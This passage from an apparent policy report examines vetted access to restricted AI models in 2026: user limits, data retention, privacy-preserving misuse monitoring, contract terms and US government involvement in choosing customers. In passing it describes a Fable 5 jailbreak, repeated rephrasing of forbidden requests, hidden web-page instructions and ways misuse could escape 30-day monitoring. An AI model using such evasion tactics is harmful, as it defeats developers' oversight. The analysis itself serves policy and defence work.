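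Many small risks can add up to a large one. If each approved institution has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misuse per year, a developer with 50 institutions has about a 5% chance of at least one case in a year. With 2,000, the chance is about 86%. This assumes that the failures are independent, but a break-in at a shared supplier could expose many institutions at once. The benefits may not grow as quickly, because the hundredth institution to scan the same software will mostly find flaws that others have already reported.

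A reviewer who looks at one application at a time won't see the combined risk of many approvals. GPT-Rosalind was released worldwide in September, and OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for university laboratories in October. Each laboratory might deserve approval by itself, but approving them all gives a thief many more accounts to try.

A developer could set a yearly limit on expected harm for the whole programme. If each institution adds $150,000 of expected harm a year, a limit of $30 million would allow 200 institutions. To admit another, the developer would have to improve security at the existing ones or end an approval that was bringing little benefit.

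## Setting conditions, watching use and withdrawing access

A reviewer who approves an institution has assessed particular people doing particular work. A reviewer who gives the eight-person firm in Ohio Red Team Access to test office networks has not considered what 60 freelancers might do with the same access at a power station. Conditions keep the institution's use close to what the reviewer approved, and monitoring helps the developer notice when that use changes.

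### Users, workspaces and purposes

According to Anthropic, the limits of 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access include every administrator of the organisation's account. The limits matter because each extra login is another that a thief could steal or an employee could misuse. If the chance of either is 1% per user per year, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 8% with eight users, 22% with 25, and 53% with 75.

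A limit of 75 users does not restrain the Ohio firm. The rule that it can add only people from the team named in its application is much more useful. A reviewer could also set each customer's limit at the number of users it asked for, plus a few spare.

Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes how approved customers turn on their access. An administrator attaches the permission to a workspace, a separate area of the account with its own members, and the relaxed safeguards apply only to requests from that workspace. Cyber customers can't use their default workspace for this. Anthropic also advises them to reserve Specialized Access for the few people whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access, and to give no special access to employees who don't do security work.

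OpenAI applies the limit to each request. OpenAI says that approval for Daybreak takes effect only after an administrator enables it, and that in the app for Codex, its programming tool, the user must then switch it on. An analyst who leaves it off while summarising a web page works under the ordinary safeguards, so the model is more likely to refuse any hidden instructions on the page to attack something.

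Purpose limits are harder to enforce than user limits, because software can count users but can't easily tell one research project from another. OpenAI's biology terms limit customers to the research described in their approved application. If that application said only "cancer research", almost any experiment on human cells would fit. A narrower description, such as "designing antibodies against two named tumour proteins", would give OpenAI something to compare with later use.

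Some acts stay forbidden whatever the purpose. Anthropic bans acts such as extortion at every tier, along with any request that states malicious intent, though the second rule will catch only careless attackers. OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse also covers work that goes beyond what a tester was given permission to do. A tester hired to examine a hospital's website breaks this rule by moving on to the patient database, even with good intentions.

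A badly chosen condition can defeat the purpose of access. Tech Jack Solutions reported that Project Glasswing's original confidentiality terms stopped partners from telling outsiders about the flaws they found. Outsiders usually can't fix a flaw in their own code until the partner tells them about it. Anthropic reportedly changed the terms later to let partners inform other security teams, open-source maintainers and the public.

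### Serving outside customers

Members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program need separate approval for each service or product they offer to customers. Anthropic divides these offerings into three types. Bug bounties that members pursue independently count as internal work instead.

| | Managed service | Constrained product | Unconstrained product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs the model | The approved firm's staff | The firm's software; customers can't direct the model | Customers may write their own prompts |
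| What customers receive | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Results from the product, but never the model's raw output | Possibly the raw output |
| Status in early December 2026 | Open to applications | Open only for defensive work under Defense Access, with data retention on | Not available |

A client of a managed service can still try to misuse the firm, for example by asking it to test a competitor's network or to supply a working exploit for attacking someone else. But a trained person handles the job, and can check who owns the network and leave the exploit out of the report.

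The approved team might not look at individual requests to a constrained product. A thief could upload stolen source code to a scanning product and receive a list of flaws to attack. The thief couldn't tell the model to write the attack, which limits the damage, and the stored records might reveal what happened. Still, a product with 5,000 customers gives the model's results to many people the developer has never checked.

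The developer has vetted the seller of an unconstrained product, but not the customers who write the prompts. The seller could vet them itself, but the developer would then be relying on a company that earns money from each approval. Anthropic has good reason to keep this option closed for now.

OpenAI's rules for ordinary Daybreak customers look stricter, but its partner programme allows much of what they forbid. The ordinary rules ban resale, embedding the model in products for outsiders, and passing outsiders' requests through an approved account. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes managed services, in which the partner's trained staff operate the model, and product integrations, in which customers get selected results from a limited workflow. ITPro reported that direct access to the model stayed with the partners when the programme began.

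Anthropic and OpenAI allow similar arrangements, but Anthropic's is easier for a small firm to enter. Any approved customer can apply to Anthropic, whereas OpenAI asks companies to register their interest and contacts those whose plans fit. OpenAI's engineers then help those companies build the safeguards.

OpenAI may also allow stronger capabilities inside products. Anthropic limits constrained products to its lowest tier, whereas Cisco is testing both Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in its scanners. Red can write exploits, so a flaw in a product that uses it could do more harm. OpenAI's closer involvement in building such products is a sensible precaution.

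### Thirty days of records

Developers can enforce many of these conditions only if they can see what customers do. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Mythos-class models took effect on 9 June and also covers organisations that previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. A single request may look like a mistake, but not when records show 300 of them in an hour. Records can also reveal a stolen login, because the thief probably uses the model differently from the account's owner.

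By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and each review is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic normally deletes the data after 30 days, but its *API and data retention* says the company may keep flagged sessions for up to two years.

Many institutions still can't let a developer store records of their use. A law firm has privileged documents, and a bank may have rules about who can see news of a merger. A testing firm's records would include flaws that its clients haven't fixed, so storing those records with a developer gives thieves a second place to steal them from.

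Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, data retention for these models overrides any earlier promise of zero data retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reported in June that companies could not opt out. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quoted an Anthropic risk report that called the retention rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers". Anthropic thought the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

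In September Anthropic began offering exemptions that, according to its *Covered Models*, let eligible organisations temporarily use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic may withdraw the option, for example after misuse. Members of the Cyber Verification Program who have an exemption can use it for every model in the programme, also only for internal work.

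The programme normally requires that people can review automated safety flags, but Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, doesn't yet support this. For now, Anthropic therefore admits Bedrock customers only if they are exempt from data retention, so customers willing to let Anthropic store their data have to wait.

For an exempt cyber customer, Anthropic relaxes safeguards and stores no record of use, although its remaining real-time classifiers still run. That might be acceptable for a bank that records its own staff's use and has people to investigate it, but it would be hard to justify for a new testing firm with one administrator.

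Keeping records for thirty days also has limits, because a disloyal employee who asks one suspicious question every six weeks may never have two in the records at once, unless the first was flagged.

### Checking records that the developer doesn't hold

Both companies are building systems that look for patterns without giving their staff the underlying conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the version it announced in September:

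1. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys if it chooses.
2. Anthropic's automated systems examine a moving window of recent traffic. They look for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen logins.
3. When they find something, they alert the customer, whose own staff investigate. No Anthropic employee has to read the content.

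Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, including large banks whose staff are already trained and cleared to see the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A small firm may find this difficult. Customers also lose some features, including the service for processing large batches of requests.

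By early December, Anthropic's technical documentation listed the system among the arrangements Anthropic offered, but the rules of the Cyber Verification Program still described it as not generally available. The documentation also says Anthropic may keep flagged content under any arrangement. A customer should ask how that fits with a system in which Anthropic's staff don't need to see flagged content.

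According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's Private Safety Processing system keeps content on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that OpenAI's staff don't have. Automated checks compare related requests. If they raise an alert, the customer receives it in full, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention must have this system set up.

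OpenAI's data-control rules let it withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI staff may then read conversations that the classifiers flag.

If an employee at a vetted bank misuses the model, the bank is probably the right place to send the alert, but if the vetted company is a front for criminals, the alert goes to the criminals. OpenAI would at least know that the account had set off a severe alert. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether it would get even that summary. A developer should want that summary for any customer with relaxed safeguards.

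Customers also need a way to confirm that a system reading their data does only what the developer promised. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discussed possible tools, including confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing processes data in a sealed part of a computer that the computer's operator can't look into, and remote attestation lets an outsider check what software is running there. Tetali named software updates, appeals and security incidents among the remaining challenges. An update, for instance, replaces the program that the customer checked.

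CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports that the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia also thought verification would be harder than making the system work. Gogia said that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information, and that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

### What a customer promises in the contract

OpenAI's terms for biologists who use its mainline models show what a developer can demand in a contract. The customer must keep its application accurate after approval and tell OpenAI about material changes. The person who signs also promises to report any inaccuracy immediately. If the safety lead named in the application leaves, for example, the laboratory can't wait until a yearly review to tell OpenAI. Lying in the application is a material breach of contract, and so is failing to correct it.

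The 24-hour reporting duty covers misuse, unauthorised access and any violation of the terms. It is most useful when the laboratory knows about something that OpenAI's monitors can't detect, such as a researcher lending a colleague a password.

OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, at its sole discretion, to protect the safety and security of its services or its business. A laboratory manager who isn't sure whether an incident was serious may fear that reporting it honestly will stop the whole team's work. OpenAI could reduce that fear by promising that a prompt report of an accident won't by itself end access.

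The customer must also indemnify OpenAI, which means paying its costs if someone uses the approved logins in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim over it. The wording covers "any use", so it could include use by someone who stole a login. Government bodies that can't legally agree to this are exempt. An indemnity gives a large drug company a strong reason to protect its accounts. It offers OpenAI much less protection when the customer has only $2 million in the bank and couldn't pay for the damage from an outbreak.

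OpenAI can change these terms by posting a new version, which customers accept by continuing to use the programme. Changes don't apply to past conduct. OpenAI can tighten a rule quickly when it learns of a new danger, but a laboratory midway through a three-year project has no guarantee that it can finish under the rules it signed.

### Suspension, removal and appeal

Some breaches have automatic consequences. For example, an organisation that exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's Console loses its special access. Serving outside customers without approval is grounds for removal from the programme. Anthropic also says it may review, narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

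Providers should narrow access more often, rather than choosing only between full access and none. Suppose Anthropic's monitoring finds that a tester at the Ohio firm has attacked an address that isn't in any client's contract. The tester may have mistyped it, the client may have forgotten to list one of its servers, or someone may have stolen the tester's login. Anthropic could suspend that user at once and ask the firm's owner for the signed permission. If the tester did it deliberately, the firm should lose Red Team Access until the reviewer has looked at its supervision, and if the owner knew, the firm should lose all access.

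Suspending access quickly is reasonable because the next request could cause irreversible harm. Ending access doesn't recover exploits the model has already written, so a developer should also require the customer to account for them.

An applicant refused by Anthropic can keep using the public models and any lower tier it has, and may reapply after seven days. But Anthropic's public programme rules don't describe an appeal for institutions that lose access, or guarantee a second reviewer. OpenAI lets customers under Private Safety Processing appeal by sharing relevant information, and its support staff handle complaints about blocked requests, but the Daybreak rules set no deadline for an answer.

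Privacy makes appeals harder. If only the customer has the full record, an honest firm may have to show OpenAI confidential client files to clear its name, and a dishonest one can choose which files to show. A fair procedure would at least tell the institution why its access was suspended, assign a different reviewer and set a date for the decision. The developer could withhold details that would help an attacker avoid detection.

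### When to loosen restrictions

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations it had chosen. By November, any security team or individual researcher could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the verification programme. According to Anthropic, the price also fell by about two-thirds, to $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written.

Anthropic added conditions as it widened access. The new tiers came with user limits and separate rules for outside customers, and stricter login rules for Defense Access follow on 15 December. This is sensible, because a developer that knows less about each customer needs more safeguards that don't depend on that knowledge.

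The speed of the change doesn't prove that the risk fell. Forrester argued in June that a company close to selling shares to the public was never going to withhold its most capable model indefinitely. Customer demand is a reason to review a restriction, but it isn't evidence that removing it is safe. A developer should therefore be able to name what has changed since it set the restriction. For example, classifiers may have become more precise, competitors may offer the same capability, or a year of well-monitored use may have produced few incidents.

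Defenders also need to have used their head start. By early November, maintainers still had not fixed most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. This is a good reason to loosen access to tools that check and repair flaws before loosening access to tools that exploit them. Anthropic has partly followed this order, since anyone can use Fable to look for flaws but writing exploits still requires approval.

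A developer can also loosen restrictions on older models first. OpenAI does this with Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers can do useful work with the older model while OpenAI learns more about the new one.

The developer still hosts the model, so it can try a looser rule for three months and restore the old one if misuse rises. It should decide beforehand what would count as a bad result, such as two confirmed cases of diversion, because many customers will depend on the new access by the end of the trial.

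## When a government takes part in the decision

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI largely chose their own partners for restricted models. Within a month, the US government had asked to take part in that choice, forced Anthropic to switch off two models, and got OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model to about 20 companies. Officials have published very little about how they decide. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies and from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

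### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to build a secret test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".

Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. If a developer planned to give a new model to banks and power companies on 1 March 2027, the government could use it from 30 January, while the public might wait much longer.

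This arrangement gives officials time with the model and a say in choosing partners, but no power to stop a release. Trump included a clause that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this clause limits only what officials may do under that section, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws.

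The order could also widen access. Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A developer that ranks applicants by how many people depend on them would probably reach these institutions last.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Ten days after the order, the government used another of its powers, export control. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had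 sent the directive.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. A company with hundreds of millions of users rarely knows their citizenship, and it could not find out in an evening. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export").

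The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Researchers at Amazon had reported it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. That may well be right, but Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, and the government never published its own version of the evidence.

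The legal basis was also uncertain. The government relied on a 2018 export law and its deemed-export rules. According to War on the Rocks, it is unsettled whether either applies when a foreigner receives answers from a model whose weights stay on American computers. Tech Policy Press reported that a group of cybersecurity leaders organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, urged the administration in an open letter to reverse the decision.

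On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reports that the set included more than 100 companies and institutions, based on one anonymous source who spoke to Reuters. About 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier that month, according to Fortune (2026). Officials did not explain how they chose the organisations that regained access.

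Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. This makes sense only if officials trusted a list of known institutions more than Anthropic's classifiers. The decision is an endorsement of vetted access, but nobody outside the government can tell what checks officials made.

Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Everyone could use Fable again. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access at its discretion, as Axios reported in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

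### Who approved the customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the government had asked for this, and describes the group as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording leaves open the most important point, which is whether OpenAI asked the government's permission to include these partners or only told it who they were.

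The Information first reported a 25 June memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during ...". In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the company sent the government a list and got feedback on it, but that they could not share details of how the White House was approving customers. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

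Together, these reports are good evidence that officials reviewed individual customers and that OpenAI treated their answer as binding. The evidence comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which had an interest in blaming the delay on someone else, but if its chief executive had invented a government veto, the claim would have been easy to contradict. The reports don't show whether officials rejected any customers or what they looked for.

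Two further details are less certain. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the group at around 20 companies. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing only one unnamed person, reported that the request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy.

OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but objected to them as a "long-term default" because they kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch. The restricted preview had lasted about two weeks.

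### What Gold Eagle does

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump had called for in the June order. CNN's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) describes its purpose as coordinating defences across critical infrastructure. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it collects reports of flaws from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs, but it doesn't order companies to fix anything. At the launch, officials had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how they would protect the data. The lack of a stated plan for protecting the data is a serious gap, because attackers would like to steal a list of unfixed flaws in American power stations.

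Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, though they saw some value in helping organisations decide what to fix first.

The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays a CNBC report published three days after the launch. In that report, two unnamed people said the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would now need explicit government approval, and one of them said Gold Eagle would give that approval. A White House official denied this to CNBC, saying that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

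The denial is hard to accept as it stands, because two weeks earlier Lutnick had written publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". But the claim about Gold Eagle is also doubtful. The June order gives the clearinghouse no role in deciding who may use a model, and covers the choice of partners in a separate section, under different arrangements. Anthropic would also struggle to meet its two-day target for its lowest cybersecurity tier if officials had to approve every applicant. The sources may have described a plan that the government narrowed or dropped.

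### The August framework and what followed

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline and discussed it with the main AI companies at the White House on 4 August. It decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of the contents from other reports and from people who knew about the briefing:

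- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said that neither phrase had a clear definition.
- Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days before release, as close to launch-ready as possible.
- During the review the model sits in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own staff may have only limited use of it.

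Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported that models with published weights fall outside the plan. That is a strange gap for a security scheme, since nobody can recall published weights. It may reflect what the government can control, because many of the best open models are Chinese and their makers would be unlikely to give them to the NSA before release.

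Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft of the framework and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. The White House accepted at least one of their requests, to leave the companies free to run comparison tests during development. Smaller developers had no such chance. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed basic questions that outsiders couldn't answer in *The Many Open Questions*, including whether a developer may share a covered model with foreign governments.

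The administration then turned to the developers' own safety controls. On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary accord that included independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In October the White House's AI task force adopted its charter (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). On 3 December the task force agreed on a schedule with the six companies that had signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Under the schedule, reported in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), each company is to hire an outside auditor, form a team to monitor model safety and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls,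 and it will aim to hold a review by an independent board committee.

These pledges may help with the problem, discussed earlier, that developers judge their own safeguards. An auditor could, for example, check whether a company really applies its vetting rules. But the auditors have no binding deadline, and none of the five commitments covers how officials help choose customers. As of early December 2026, the government still has not published criteria for institutions that want a restricted model.

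### Joint review in Anthropic's programmes

The government also takes part in Anthropic's own programmes by jointly reviewing every application for Specialized Access and helping to design the Life Sciences Verification Program.

Proportionality suggests limiting joint review with government officials to the top tier, where applications are riskiest. A firm that wants to attack power grids and interbank payment systems, even with permission, could do enormous damage if it turned out to be a front, far more than a hospital analyst who wants to study a computer virus. Sending thousands of such analysts' applications to a federal agency would swamp it and delay urgent work.

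Reviewing an application "together" could mean that officials compare a few names with intelligence files and report back, or that they hold a veto. An applicant would also want to know which agency sees its file and how long the agency keeps it. Anthropic sets no target time for decisions at this tier, so a company that hears nothing for two months can't tell whether Anthropic or an official has doubts about it, or whether its application is waiting in a queue.

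Anthropic is also in an awkward position. The Pentagon is still defending in court its decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, while other officials are helping the company decide who can be trusted with its most dangerous tools.

### Access from outside the United States

Since 30 June, Anthropic has not needed an export licence to offer Fable and Mythos abroad. Even so, Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations when it launched in September.

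Anthropic seems to expect foreign applicants for Mythos 5.2, since it accepts Britain's CHECK accreditation from testing firms. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind worldwide, except for its US-only plan for university laboratories.

The highest tier may be the hardest for a foreign institution to accept. A German grid operator that applied for Specialized Access would have to explain which attacks on its systems it wanted to test, and US officials would take part in the review. Germany's government might reasonably object, however friendly the two countries are.

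Limits by nationality also apply to foreign employees of American companies. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the US law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised developers and their customers to consider controls for checking the nationality of AI users. If one of the eight testers at the Ohio firm were Canadian, the June directive would have barred that tester from using Mythos 5, even from the firm's own office. The usual identity check might not have revealed the tester's nationality, because an American driving licence doesn't show citizenship.

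Nationality is a fairly weak predictor of whether someone will misuse a model. It matters more when a hostile state could put pressure on the person, but the June directive treated Canadians and Russians alike. Checking who employs the tester and who supervises the work would exclude far fewer honest people than screening by nationality.

Allied governments mostly responded by asking for access while preparing for the possibility that they might be denied it. Some members of Glasswing kept the older Mythos Preview during the suspension, but Techzine named the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which had been invited to the project, among the European participants affected. On 1 July, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission wanted to intensify talks with Anthropic about Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign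 minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help to shape such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that the suspension will push other countries to build their own models or rely on ones with published weights, many of them Chinese. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere, which stands to gain from such efforts, summed up foreign governments' attitude to the American system for Axios: "We'll build around what we can't." The paper cites a group of British defence companies, including BAE Systems, that has announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore, whose national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Some of these plans began before June, so the suspension can't be their only cause.

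If that happens, a restriction meant to keep dangerous tools from hostile users will also have reduced the number of users American developers can monitor.

### Why a government role could help

Officials can know things about an applicant that no developer can find out. Suppose a Texas company tests control systems for power stations, and a foreign investment fund owns a third of it. A reviewer at Anthropic can look up the fund's name and perhaps its directors. An intelligence agency may know that one director works for a foreign spy service, or that the fund is legitimate. Confirmation that the fund is legitimate helps the applicant, because a cautious developer might have refused access without it.

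A government can also track applications across companies. If OpenAI refuses a suspicious firm, the firm can apply to Anthropic, which may never hear about the refusal. An agency that works with both companies could warn Anthropic.

The other main argument, as in the Pentagon dispute, is that a government, unlike a developer, answers to voters. Elected governments already make similar decisions about explosives, pathogens and weapons exports.

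Many critics of the 2026 process accept that the government should have some role in release decisions. De Mooy (2026) grants in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. In its statement protesting the suspension, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law.

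But voters can judge only what they can see. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for enforceable federal AI rules, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Someone who disliked the choice of the organisations that got Mythos 5 back in June would not know which official to blame. Secrecy seriously weakens the argument from democracy, but it does little to weaken the intelligence argument, since the files would be secret anyway.

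### A voluntary scheme that can work like a licence

A licensing system requires people to get permission before they act and imposes consequences if they don't. The text of Executive Order 14409 does neither. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the government's conduct did both. It points out that the government shut down Anthropic's models on 12 June and that two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a request it plainly disliked.

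Some of the criticism comes from outside the left. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the August framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The June shutdown did not strictly contradict the clause that disclaims licensing, although the Center calls it a stark contradiction. The Commerce Department acted under export law, and the clause limits only one section of the order. This makes the clause less reassuring, because a developer can rely on the promise that the framework is voluntary and still lose its customers overnight under a different law.

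The government also has gentler forms of pressure. Campus Technology lists federal contracts, research funding and access to critical infrastructure programmes among them. RUSI adds that early cooperation may bring a developer government business. A company may therefore volunteer for reasons that have little to do with safety.

The scheme probably resembled a licence more closely in June than in the autumn. From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic could not legally offer its models to foreigners without permission, which is a licensing requirement in the ordinary sense. The arrangement for OpenAI's preview was close to one. By the autumn, Anthropic was admitting most cybersecurity customers under its own published rules, and the published evidence that a government had a say over individual customers mainly concerns the highest tier. The danger is that nothing prevents a return to the licensing requirement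 imposed in June.

Secret discretion also makes favouritism, or the suspicion of it, more likely. The Center imagines an administration that lets the Republican National Committee, but not the Democrats, use a new model before an election. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. But without published criteria, an honest administration couldn't show that it had acted fairly.

Delay has security drawbacks too. On the day CNBC's story appeared, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." One benchmark doesn't show that Kimi K3 is as good as Fable or GPT-5.6 at cyberattacks. But as Chinese models get closer to American ones, holding back an American model for two weeks protects people less,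 and defenders still go two weeks without it.

The administration says it is helping American companies and defenders. In the June order, Trump wrote that the government refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and will work with industry to deploy the best and most secure technology quickly. Lutnick said that the work on Fable 5 had strengthened American leadership in AI. Some secrecy is also defensible, because attackers could use a published cyberattack test to measure and improve their own models. That justifies hiding the test questions, but not the deadline or the reasons for choosing one hospital over another.

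### Proposed reforms

De Mooy makes the most detailed proposals. The table compares several of them with the events of 2026 and lists the main difficulty with each.

| Proposal | What it could have changed in 2026 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A maximum review period, with release when time runs out | OpenAI would have known in June when its preview had to end | An understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through |
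| Written reasons for each decision | Anthropic would have known on 12 June exactly what officials feared | Reasons can expose intelligence sources |
| Published criteria for partners | Organisations left out on 26 June could have seen what they lacked | Impostors learn what to fake |
| Appeal to a different authority | Someone outside the Commerce Department could have examined the jailbreak | The person hearing the appeal needs both a security clearance and technical skill |
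| Yearly public figures on reviews and outcomes | Voters could see how often officials delayed a model | With so few models, the figures may identify companies |

These difficulties are not new. The US committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies uses classified information and still works to legal deadlines. De Mooy points out that export officials have long published the encryption strength that triggers a review while keeping their methods secret.

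When officials miss a deadline, automatic approval makes more sense for releasing a model than for granting an applicant access. A released model still has the developer's own safeguards, and delaying it harms every customer at once. But automatically approving a firm seeking access to capabilities for attacking power grids would be reckless. The firm should keep its lower tier and get a written explanation of what is holding up the decision.

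Government involvement also makes it harder to give applicants written reasons. An agency that refuses the Texas company because of a tip from a spy can't say so in a letter. It could give the company a short unclassified summary, such as "concerns about an owner", and let an independent person with a security clearance check the full file. Even a vague summary would let an honest company offer to buy out the investor.

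Other proposals would move the whole process into law. The Center wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Representative Lori Trahan's bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight under civilian leadership. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain within 30 days, in unclassified form, what appeal developers would have.

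A statute would be the strongest fix but would take the longest. It would be the strongest because the June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Anthropic could help its own applicants much sooner if the government agreed to let it name the agency that takes part in its joint reviews, set a target date for decisions, and publish how many applications officials have opposed.

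## How vetting fails, and how well it works

A decision about who gets a restricted model can go wrong in four ways, whether a company or a government makes it. Each failure leaves different signs.

| Failure | What happens | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| False applicant | A hostile person or group wins approval under an invented or stolen identity | Several applications share an address, device or payment card; a named client has never heard of the firm |
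| Compromised partner | A thief or disloyal employee misuses an honest institution's access | Logins come at odd hours or from new places; requests look unlike the account's earlier work |
| Access passed on | An approved user gives the model, a login or the results to an outsider | The account does more work than the named team could; its findings turn up elsewhere |
| Wrongful refusal | A reviewer turns away an honest applicant | A second reviewer would have said yes; refusals cluster in one country or type of institution |

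Wrongful refusals are the easiest failures to overlook because the developer has no account to monitor, and the applicant may give up or go to a competitor.

### Three real cases

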